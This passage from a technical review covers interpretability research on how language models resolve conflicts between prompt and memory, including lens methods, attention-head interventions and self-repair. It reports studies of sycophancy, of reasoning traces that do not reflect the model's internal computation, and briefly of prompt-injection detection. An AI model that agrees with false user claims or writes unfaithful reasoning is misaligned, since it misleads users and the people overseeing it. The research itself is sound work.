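The vector $b_l$ supplies what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ translates from layer $l$'s format to the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues train both, separately for each layer, to match the model's own final predictions on ordinary text. The training never uses correct answers, so it doesn't reward the lens for finding facts that the model itself fails to use. The lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. In one layer of a small Pythia model, they also erased directions in the residual stream one at a time. The directions whose erasure most changed the lens's output also tended to be the ones that most changed the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

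The overthinking result also holds with the tuned lens, a better tool than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues used it to find overthinking in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens did not work. On a task about how two sentences relate, accuracy after wrong examples peaked at only about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so its reading is a forecast of where the computation usually goes from a given state. The forecast can be wrong on an unusual prompt, and a change of answer between layers may only mean that the computation took an atypical course. Belrose and colleagues also warn against treating logit-lens readings as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. A biased lens produces readings that move in a predictable direction, which a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't do.

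Probe results need even more caution, because probes are usually trained on the correct answers. Halawi and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on an easy task whenever the information is present in some form, whether or not later layers use it. The logit lens is a stricter test, since it finds only answers written in the direction that the model decodes at the end. But an answer in that direction at layer 14 influences the output only if it survives the remaining layers or if they respond to it, so the reading still needs support from an intervention.

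### Early exit as a safeguard

The way the readings change across layers can be useful even if no layer's reading is correct. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to tell a model to ignore its instructions. They recorded how Pythia-12B's predictions changed from layer to layer on normal prompts for nine tasks, and flagged prompts whose predictions changed differently. The method detected the attacks almost perfectly on five tasks. A simpler check, which tests only whether a middle layer's state is unusual, worked about as well on those five and better on some of the others.

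*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses early exit to defend against misleading context. The system checks each layer in turn and stops at the first one whose top answer has a probability above a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the context and uses the model's answer to the question alone. The researchers set the threshold using a sample of questions, half with helpful context and half with harmful, so that context lowers accuracy by at most a chosen amount compared with no context.

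They tested four Llama models on eight classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. They also tested an older model, T5-Large, on SQuAD v2.0, where some passages don't answer the question but contain a plausible wrong answer. The loss stayed within the chosen limit in every test. With a limit of five percentage points, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average than under an earlier way of setting the threshold, and on SQuAD the reduction reached 81.8%. Both reductions are relative to that earlier method, which was very cautious, not to running the whole model.

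Much of the saving comes from how Wynn and colleagues count harm. Suppose context causes 10 new errors in 100 questions and corrects 8 existing ones. The earlier method ignores the corrections and records a loss of 10 points, which exceeds a limit of 5. Wynn and colleagues record a net loss of 2, which is within the limit. This makes the system practical, but the guarantee covers only the average over a mixture of prompts. They acknowledge that the loss from harmful context alone can still exceed the limit.

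In the first half of the network, the models were often highly confident in wrong answers, so the system never exits before the halfway point. On SQuAD, it discarded the context for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without context was better 71% of the time. Running the model again without the suspect text gets its answer from memory more directly than reading from the middle of a run that includes the text.

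### When the user is wrong

Users more often pressure a model by stating a false opinion than by putting wrong examples in the prompt. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with such opinions. When the model has learned the right answer, sycophancy is a form of context-memory conflict.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters, agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

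In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens showed no clear preference among the options in the first ten. Between layers 16 and 19, the model began to favour the correct option when the question stood alone, and the user's option when the prompt included the user's opinion. The correct option never gained a strong lead when the opinion was present. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion keeps a preference for the correct answer from forming. Activation patching at these layers could reduce sycophancy, which supports the view that the outcome depends on them.

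The measure shows which option leads at each layer but not by how much, because it sets the lowest of the four options' logits to 0 and the highest to 1. A lead of a hundredth of a point looks the same as a lead of ten, so small differences in early layers mean little.

Pandey (2026) argues the opposite in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Each prompt gives a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" Pandey decoded every layer of three models and compared the prompts where the model corrected the user with those where it agreed. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average scores at the layer where the gap was largest and at the last layer.

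| Model | Largest difference | Difference at last layer | Excess of largest over last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 (layer 19 of 26) | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 (layer 30 of 32) | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 (layer 80 of 80) | 1.9 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a lean towards the correct answer that later layers override. In Llama-3.1-70B the difference was largest at the very end, so there was no sign of an override. Pandey suggests that larger models spread the override over many components. A simpler explanation is that this model has no override, at least on these prompts.

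The peaks are doubtful evidence of an override even in the smaller models. If the model had first leaned towards the truth on the prompts where it ended up agreeing, those prompts should have looked like the others in the middle layers, and the difference between the two groups should have grown later. A large difference in the middle layers shows that the groups had already separated, and the model may have favoured agreement on one of them from then on. Testing for an override requires knowing which answer is ahead on the sycophantic prompts alone. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. With a tuned lens for each of three open models, it subtracts the sycophantic answer's logit from the unbiased answer's at every layer, so a positive number means that the unbiased answer is ahead.

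Pandey's stronger evidence comes from attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads that responded most to whether a user's claim was false were also among the 15 that responded most to false statements presented alone. Switching off the shared heads raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). The model apparently detects when a claim is false, and this normally makes it less likely to agree. In Qwen3-8B, however, switching off the equivalent heads lowered agreement by 61 points, so the same kind of head can evidently reduce agreement in one model and increase it in another. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so it can't show that the model's knowledge was intact.

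### Late in the network, early in the text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes a full pass through all the layers, so a model can reach an answer in its late layers and still reach it early in the text.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models, three of them trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer at each layer. This probability was close to chance in the early layers and often rose steeply near the last. In 12 of 14 tests on Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise came in the final 13% of layers.

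Wang and colleagues placed the turning point of the same model at layer 19, well before this rise. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared four options with each other, while Li and colleagues measured one answer's probability against the whole vocabulary. At layer 19, one option can be more probable than the other three while all four are still very improbable. Such an early lead is a tendency, and it would be misleading to call it an answer the model had reached.

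In the written text, by contrast, the answer often settled early. On one planning puzzle, the largest R1-trained model gave the right answer a probability above 80% from the first step and then wrote more than 30 further steps. Across all models and tasks, only 61.9% of steps had an internal reading that matched the text on whether the model had reached the answer.

To test whether the model uses what these readings detect, Li and colleagues suppressed the answer's direction in the residual stream and checked whether the final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the same R1-trained model, suppressing it halfway up the network caused such a change on 10% of planning puzzles, while suppressing it at 86% of the network's depth did so on 55%. On mathematics problems the effect was largest halfway up, at 40%, so the answer is not always settled late in the network.

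Each of these percentages is based on 20 problems, and the intervention was often severe. At a strength of 1, it removes the answer's component from the state. At 10, the highest strength tested, it replaces the component with −9 times itself. Some outputs became repeated fragments of a word, which makes a right answer wrong but reveals little about how the model had chosen it.

Li and colleagues show that a lens reading can be a very poor measure of a model's knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B had to find the smallest value of an expression. When it wrote out an inequality that gives the answer, 16, the lens reading for the correct answer was a probability of 0.00. The reading jumped to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model stated the answer by writing "Therefore, the minimum value is 16".

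In the other example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 89% throughout a physics problem, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. The model may have reached the right speed by a route it didn't write down. Or it may have memorised the letter from a copy of the test in its training text, or favoured B for some unrelated reason.

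### Did the model know the truth?

The memory answer can score higher at an intermediate layer simply because the context answer takes longer to compute. In the invented example from earlier, parametric knowledge adds 3 points to "Warsaw" and the prompt adds 4 to "London". If the first contribution is complete by layer 14 and the second arrives afterwards, an early exit at layer 14 gives "Warsaw" and the last layer gives "London", even though the 3 points for "Warsaw" are still in the sum. Halawi and colleagues suggest that such a delay may occur because the copying heads depend on complex features of the earlier examples, which the model has to compute first.

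A true override would require later components that respond to the memory answer, such as a head that detects "Warsaw" and lowers its score. An experimenter could check by removing the 3 points for "Warsaw" at layer 14 and measuring what the later heads then do. If they still add 4 points to "London", the two pathways are only competing. Removing the copying heads, as Halawi and colleagues did, can't distinguish an override from competition, because it would help the correct answer in both cases. Pandey's result for Gemma-2-2B also fits plain competition, since agreement becomes more common when a signal that counts against it is removed.

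"Knew" is also an overstatement. The readings show that an answer was ahead at some layer, by a margin that may be tiny or an artefact of the lens. They don't show that the model would rely on this answer in its reasoning or other replies. The same problem arises when probes find knowledge that a model doesn't express in its output. For Llama-3.1-8B with a mistaken user, the usual description is wrong even about the order of events, because on average the correct option never had a strong lead.

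GPT-J comes closest to fitting the description when it is shown wrong examples. Its accuracy fell from 47.7% at layer 16 to 37.4% at the last layer, so a right answer became wrong on at least 10% of prompts. The true share may be higher, because any wrong answers that became right would have offset part of the drop. On most other prompts, the answer was already wrong at layer 16 or stayed right through the last layer.

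## Changing single components when the prompt contradicts memory

To find out which parts of a model put one answer ahead of another, researchers have to change those parts and see how the output changes. Ortu and colleagues did this in 2024 on the smallest GPT-2 and on Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts for each model of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 gave the context answer, here "Google", for 96% of the prompts, though one sentence in the paper mistakenly gives this figure for the memory answer. Pythia gave the context answer less often, and gave the memory answer, "Apple", 30% of the time.

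### Two heads that work against "Google"

In GPT-2's early layers, information favouring "Apple" is mainly at the position of "iPhone", while information favouring "Google" is at the position of "Google". Attention heads in later layers carry both to the last position. Ortu and colleagues measured how much each head added to the logits of the two answers. Several heads strongly favoured the context answer. Only two, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), strongly favoured the memory answer, and together they supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution in that direction. Switching off both reduced the share of memory answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

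Ortu and colleagues then strengthened these two heads by multiplying each one's attention weight from the last position to "Google" by five. They left the other 33,262 attention weights unchanged. The share of memory answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, changing three weights raised it from 30% to 50%.

Both heads that favour memory attend to "Google" and lower its logit by about 1.1 points each, while doing little for "Apple". More attention to "Google" therefore makes the model answer "Google" less often. This is surprising, because one would expect such heads to attend to "iPhone" and raise the logit of "Apple", but lowering the logit of "Google" is enough to change the answer. In the invented example from earlier, a head that took 2 points off "London" would put "Warsaw" ahead, even if the head had no information about Poland.

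### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already worked out what L10H7 does on ordinary text. In their example, the saying "All's fair in love and war", components in earlier layers predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and". L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

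Part of their evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to that single token, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 96%, when the residual stream predicts that single token, the head attends most to an earlier occurrence of it. The researchers then removed everything the head does except these two behaviors and ran the model on ordinary web text. The two behaviors accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The researchers don't know why training produces such heads, but one possibility is that the heads correct earlier components that copy too readily.

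If L10H7 suppresses copying in general, it should also suppress a true word. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the right answer in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening GPT-2's two heads fivefold reduced the share of right answers to below 90%, and strengthening them tenfold reduced it to below 70%. Pythia's three heads had a similar effect at tenfold, and the model mostly produced "the" or "also" instead. These heads therefore don't distinguish true words from false ones. They favoured memory in the original experiment because the word being copied was always false.

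Copy suppression resembles the override sought in the last section, but it acts only on words that already occur in the prompt. In the Poland prompt, it can make "London" less likely but not "Warsaw", so it can't be why a model fails to give the true capital there.

### How far the GPT-2 result carries

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the original experiments and found a mistake in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts that the model completes correctly without the false sentence, but GPT-2 does so for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137 of its own. In nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was therefore not the model's memory answer. Strengthening the two heads still had a large effect on 6,098 prompts that did meet the condition, raising the share of memory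 answers from 5% to 46%.

The choice of facts is a more serious problem. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts concern cars or computers, and most of these ask who makes a product whose name begins with the company's, such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007. Campregher and colleagues found the right answer inside the subject's name in 6,229 of the 10,000 prompts. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. Much of the rise to 50% may therefore come from copying too, since the intervention suppresses only the false word and GPT-2 can still copy "Honda" from the question. The Pythia result is less affected, because only 2,855 of its prompts contain the answer. On the rest, strengthening the heads raised memory answers from about 30% to about 40%.

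Wording affected GPT-2 as much as the intervention did. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 then gave the memory answer in 49.8% of prompts with no change to its heads, presumably because it was no longer completing a repeat of the first sentence. With both the question and stronger heads, it gave the context answer in only 175 of 4,329 prompts. But about 1,400 of its answers were then neither the memory answer nor the context answer, as one would expect from heads that suppress one word without promoting another.

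In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found just one head that strongly favoured the context answer. Switching it off or strengthening the two heads most favourable to memory raised the share of memory answers from 15% to only 22% at best. Newer models may spread this function over more heads. Alternatively, the search may have missed the important heads, since it relied on the logit lens and about half of each answer's final score appeared only in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

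### Heads that change sides

All these searches ranked heads by their average effect over many prompts, which hides any head that favours memory on some prompts and context on others. Campregher and colleagues looked for such heads by sorting the prompts by the kind of answer they require. In GPT-2, each important head varied in strength but favoured the same source for every kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, two heads switched between memory and context. One of them, L24H5, favoured context when the answer was a place and memory when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was 0.03 points, so the usual ranking would have missed it.

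Jin and colleagues (2024) divided the most influential heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and steered models by switching off one kind or the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this proposal in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* by varying the form of the false claim instead of the subject. The division is still in use, for example in *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares models before and after instruction training.

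Li, Chen and Tong asked Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, about capital cities. The prompt contained either no false claim, a single false sentence, or a coherent passage arguing for the false answer. Using the single-sentence prompts, they switched off one attention head at a time and picked the four whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer. The table shows the effect of removing the same four heads when the prompt contained a passage.

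| Head (layer, number) | Change in context answer, single sentence | Change in context answer, passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. The paper calls all four "context heads", which is confusing because those two suppressed the context answer after a single sentence.

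Li, Chen and Tong also switched off larger parts of the model, such as all the attention heads in a layer. Almost any such removal made the memory answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely when there was a persuasive passage. This is weaker evidence that components change roles, because general damage would have the same effect. If a model nearly always recalls the capital when there is no conflict and nearly always follows a persuasive passage, damage can only make it do either less often. General damage may also explain part of the reversal in the two heads, though 0.17 is a large effect for a single head.

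Changes that help individually can also interfere with one another. With a persuasive passage in the prompt, Gemma gave the memory answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the single most useful head raised this to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24. Changing the top ten brought it back down to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when changed alone. This is probably because changing earlier heads alters the residual stream that later heads read, so the later heads no longer behave as they did when the researchers tested them individually.

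Li, Chen and Tong show how this could happen in a toy model with two layers and one head in each. The model has to perform two tasks: recalling a stored fact about a subject, and repeating whatever word followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The first head records at each position which word came before. The second head uses this record to find the word to repeat, but it also attends to the subject and retrieves the fact stored about it. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the memory answer wins if

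$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3$$

Here $C_2$ sets how strongly the second head attends to the subject, and $C_4$ sets how strongly it then promotes the stored fact. $C_1$ and $C_3$ do the same for the word to repeat. The same head thus produces both answers, and these settings determine which one it promotes more.

Suppose the model is giving the context answer and an experimenter wants the memory answer. Removing either head would weaken the context answer, so both look like context heads. But once the first head is gone, the second can no longer find the word to repeat and only recalls facts, so removing it as well destroys the memory answer. Li, Chen and Tong prove that, under simplified conditions, ordinary training can produce a shared head like the second one, which both repeats words from the context and recalls facts. Shared heads are therefore a plausible explanation for the results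 in Gemma, but the proof doesn't establish that Gemma's heads work this way.

### Running the model twice

The proposed remedy is a steering method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first strengthens or weakens each head separately on a few sample questions (four in the main experiments) under all three conditions. It then keeps only the heads for which this change doesn't make the desired answer less likely in any condition, and selects the best of them, typically five.

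The model then answers each new question in two runs. The first run is normal, and the program saves the output of every selected head. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of the saved output to whatever the head now produces:

$$\tilde{o}_h = o_h^{(2)} + \alpha_h\, o_h^{(1)}$$

The saved output of head $h$ is $o_h^{(1)}$, its output in the second run is $o_h^{(2)}$, and $\alpha_h$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changes to other heads don't affect the correction. With a single run, changing an early head would alter the output of a later one, and scaling that altered output could push in the wrong direction.

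The table gives Gemma's average accuracy on six kinds of fact. In the conflict conditions, a right answer means the model did not follow the false claim in the prompt.

| Method | No conflict | Single false sentence | Persuasive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
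| JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The second run accounts for about 16 to 21 points of the improvement when the prompt contradicts memory. Li, Chen and Tong chose the heads using only capital cities, but the method also worked for athletes, authors and companies. The method can also make models rely more on the prompt. On five tests where that was the right response, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%. Pham and colleagues later used the method on contradictory facts they had planted in models during training.

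JuICE cannot determine whether the prompt or the memory is correct, so someone has to choose in advance which one to favor. The passage cut Gemma's accuracy from 78.1% to 0.2%, but adjusting a few heads restored nearly all of it, so the model could still retrieve the facts. At least for capitals, the restored answers also can't have been copied from the subject's name, as happened in GPT-2. Accuracy on capitals with a persuasive passage rose from 1.1% to 93.0%.

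### When other parts compensate

Many of these experiments infer a component's role from what changes when it is removed, but other components may compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from unrelated prompts and tracked the logit of the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more to that logit than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss.

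A component therefore has two different effects on an answer. Its direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit itself. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when an experimenter removes it and lets the later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

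If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit.

Copy suppression is one reason a model can compensate when researchers remove some of its attention heads. McDougall and colleagues studied sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives something to a person whose name GPT-2 has to supply. Three heads copy "John" to the output, and two others, L10H7 and L11H10, partly suppress it. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Backup heads also contributed. They normally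 attend less to "John" once earlier heads have copied it, but with the copying heads gone, the backup heads attended to the name and copied it themselves.

Some self-repair comes from normalization. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head that agrees with the others usually shrinks the stream, so everything that remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

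Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the model isn't responding to damage. Suppose that one component adds 1 point to an answer and a later one always takes away 70% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first lowers the answer by only 0.3 points, which looks like repair, but the second component is following the same rule as before. They call the second component a counterweight. A backup that switches on when needed should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to every small reduction.

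Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening the signal in steps while four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, mostly single neurons, 68 had a roughly linear response, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three strengths of the signal also predicted the response at strengths in between. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda think it probably has several. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is good for the task they studied, but they measured one true-or-false answer and chose units whose output relates to words such as "true" and "lie". Rescaling the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their tests, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text, so the causes probably differ between tasks.

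Whatever its cause, compensation makes it risky to conclude that a component is unimportant just because removing it changes little. When McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7, L11H10 often compensated for the loss, so an experimenter who tested each head alone could underrate both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two uses of activation patching. Inserting a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and inserting its normal output into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. A head that copies "London" could be sufficient to produce that answer but not necessary, because another head would copy the word in its absence.

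Effects measured separately can't safely be added up either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which uses the sentences about John and Mary, removing only the heads outside GPT-2's known circuit for this task lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by 1.44 points. Yet removing all the heads lowers the lead by about 1.1 points less than removing the circuit alone, because the two removals have an interaction of −2.52 points. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that anyone who uses a measurement on one head to predict the effect of a change elsewhere should first ask whether the experiment could have detected an interaction between them.

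Rushing and Nanda think that researchers can still use ablation to find the parts of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and partial compensation rarely hides them. The exact percentages are less reliable. For instance, the 38.9% that Halawi and colleagues reported for five copying heads in GPT-J is a net effect that includes the rest of the model's response to the ablation, so the heads' own share of the copying could be larger.

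### Rival modules or shared parts

If memory and context each had their own module, the heads in each module should keep favoring the same source when the prompt changes. L10H7 and L11H10, the best candidates for a memory module, suppressed copied words whether true or false. Compensation complicates the result from Gemma, since removing a head might have opposite effects on two prompts only because later heads respond differently. Compensation can't explain the result from Pythia, because Campregher and colleagues measured what L24H5 adds directly to each answer in an undisturbed run, and that contribution switched from favoring one answer to favoring the other when the prompt changed.

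Some heads do have a stable function. In GPT-2, L10H7 and L11H10 kept favoring the same side when Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, and JuICE depends on finding heads whose influence is consistent across all three conditions. L10H7 suggests how this fits with the heads that switch sides. It always lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat, so the answer it favors depends on which word that is.

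The evidence therefore favours shared components whose role in a conflict depends on the input, at least in models with up to 9 billion parameters, the largest in these experiments. Researchers can often still trace one pathway from parametric knowledge and another from the text on a given prompt. But the two pathways can run through the same heads, and a head that carries the answer from memory on one prompt may carry the answer from the text on another. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

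## Training models on contradictory facts

Anyone who studies an existing model has to guess what it learned in training, and the guess can be badly wrong. GPT-2 failed on nearly half of the facts that Ortu and colleagues had treated as memorized. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model two versions of an invented fact, because they then know what each version was and how often the model saw it. They can also leave both answers out of the prompt, so that the model can't copy one and any conflict lies within its weights.

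Pham and colleagues invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. These university names are random letters, so they are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Pham and colleagues trained four open models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters on all 3,000 biographies. They also trained a clean copy of each model on one biography per person.

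After training, the models could produce both versions. When the prompt stopped just before the disputed name, GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 43% and 41%, while its clean copy gave 66% to the only version it was trained on. The researchers also tried five prompt wordings for each person. Each version was the top answer under at least one wording for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL and 65–69% in the other models. This meets both common definitions of intra-memory conflict, since the weights hold inconsistent information and the answer changes with the wording. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers looked only at the top answer.

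### Where the two versions part

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure entropy, or how widely the probabilities are spread, at each layer. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of the conflicted model and its clean copy fell together until layer 40. The clean copy's entropy then kept falling towards 0, while the conflicted model's rose towards 1. The other three models also diverged from their clean copies only near the end. Pham and colleagues conclude that a model commits to an answer early and that the conflict appears in its last few layers.

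The final value is unsurprising, because a model that has seen two universities equally often should divide its probability between them. The early commitment is more doubtful, because entropy doesn't show which token is ahead. Both models may have been narrowing down to a token that was neither university. The logit lens first shows the conflict at layer 40, but the conflict may exist earlier in a form the lens can't decode.

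To test which parts of the conflicted model affect its answer, the researchers patched it with outputs from its clean copy. They used only prompts on which the conflicted model gave the contradictory version, and counted how often patching switched it to the version the clean copy had learned. Both models received the same prompt, so the person and the wording stayed the same. The researchers patched either one attention layer or the 30 heads that contributed most to the contradictory version on that prompt.

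They repeated this with real subjects from the question set in *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), again planting a false version beside the original. The table shows how often the answer switched. The single-layer figures are for the best layer in each case.

| Model | One layer, invented facts | One layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented facts | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
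| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

Real facts were harder to switch than invented ones in every model. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the original training text, which may mention either answer any number of times in ways nobody controlled. Even the clean copy of a model was trained on that text. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers judged invented facts by the first token of the answer and real ones by the whole answer.

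The 30 heads did better than a layer of similar size, but the researchers could choose them from any layer. The advantage may come from combining several layers as much as from targeting individual heads. GPT-2 XL scored lowest on invented facts, probably because it has 1,200 heads, compared with 512 in the Llama model, and seems to spread the work over more of them.

### The case for separate circuits

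Pham and colleagues suggest that distinct circuits retrieve the two versions and that the one with the stronger signal determines the answer. For their best evidence, they took the 30 heads that contributed most to the contradictory version, dropped any that also contributed strongly to the other version, and ablated the rest. In OPT-2.7B this switched the answer on 99% of prompts about invented facts, compared with 48% when they ablated all 30. Dropping the shared heads also raised the rate from 43% to 84% in the Llama model and from 43% to 82% in Qwen3-4B, but hardly changed it in GPT-2 XL. Ablating fewer heads presumably worked better in the other three models because the shared heads had been supporting both answers.

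The researchers also used JuICE, which saves the outputs of selected heads in one run and adds them in a second, to amplify the 30 heads that most favoured the other version. This switched 84–99% of the answers about invented people.

These results show that researchers can strengthen or weaken the support for each invented fact separately. They are weaker evidence that the model stores the facts in separate places. The researchers chose the heads for each prompt because they added much more to one answer's logit than to the other's. The two answers had nearly equal probabilities on average, so removing almost any one-sided contribution could reverse their order. The heads might read from two stores, or read one store in different ways.

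At least half of the influential heads supported both answers. In each set of 30 influential heads, only 7 to 14 on average were specific to one version of an invented fact, and 5 to 11 to one version of a real fact. With real facts, ablating the specific heads switched the answer on 20% to 51% of prompts, and never switched it more often than ablating all 30 did. The evidence for separate circuits is therefore much weaker for real facts than for the invented biographies.

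Finding a shared head doesn't refute the idea either. Chughtai and colleagues found heads in Pythia that promote many countries at once, whatever landmark the prompt mentions. Similarly, a head that promotes universities in general would promote both of Cavalli's universities without holding any information about him. To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know what information the shared heads carry.

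The experiments also left out the MLPs. The same MLPs might store both universities, with different attention heads carrying them to the end of the prompt. The two pathways would then share a starting point but be separate for most of their length.

Pham and colleagues then looked for a mechanism that settles conflicts whatever the subject. They selected the heads that were among the top contributors for at least half of the people, which gave 5 heads in GPT-2 XL and 14 to 27 in the other models. Patching these heads switched 5% of the answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL, 33% in OPT-2.7B, 47% in the Llama model and 52% in Qwen3-4B. For real facts, the highest rate was 29%.

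Pham and colleagues think a dedicated circuit is unlikely, though they acknowledge that a finer search might find one. In GPT-2 XL, five heads out of 1,200 were unlikely to have much effect. In Qwen3-4B, using the same 24 heads for every prompt achieved more than half the effect of choosing 30 heads for each prompt, so much of the mechanism may well be shared across prompts. The search also ranked heads by what they add directly to an answer, so it would miss a head that settles conflicts indirectly by changing what later heads attend to.

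### Conflicts left by ordinary training

These experiments trained models on the biographies 20 or 40 times, but contradictory facts don't usually appear in training that way. Marjanović and colleagues studied facts on which ordinary training text probably disagrees. They collected 2,500 static questions, whose answers had never been edited in the Wikidata database, and 2,495 temporal questions, whose answers had changed repeatedly. Another 694 questions came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each answered every question first without context and then with a passage that supported a particular answer.

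This is the experiment behind Augenstein's report that models accept altered contexts more readily for facts that never change. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer on 78% of static questions, 61% of temporal ones and 64% of disputed ones. The other two models also switched most often on static questions. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a fact with several versions in the weights is harder to update because the passage has to override all of them.

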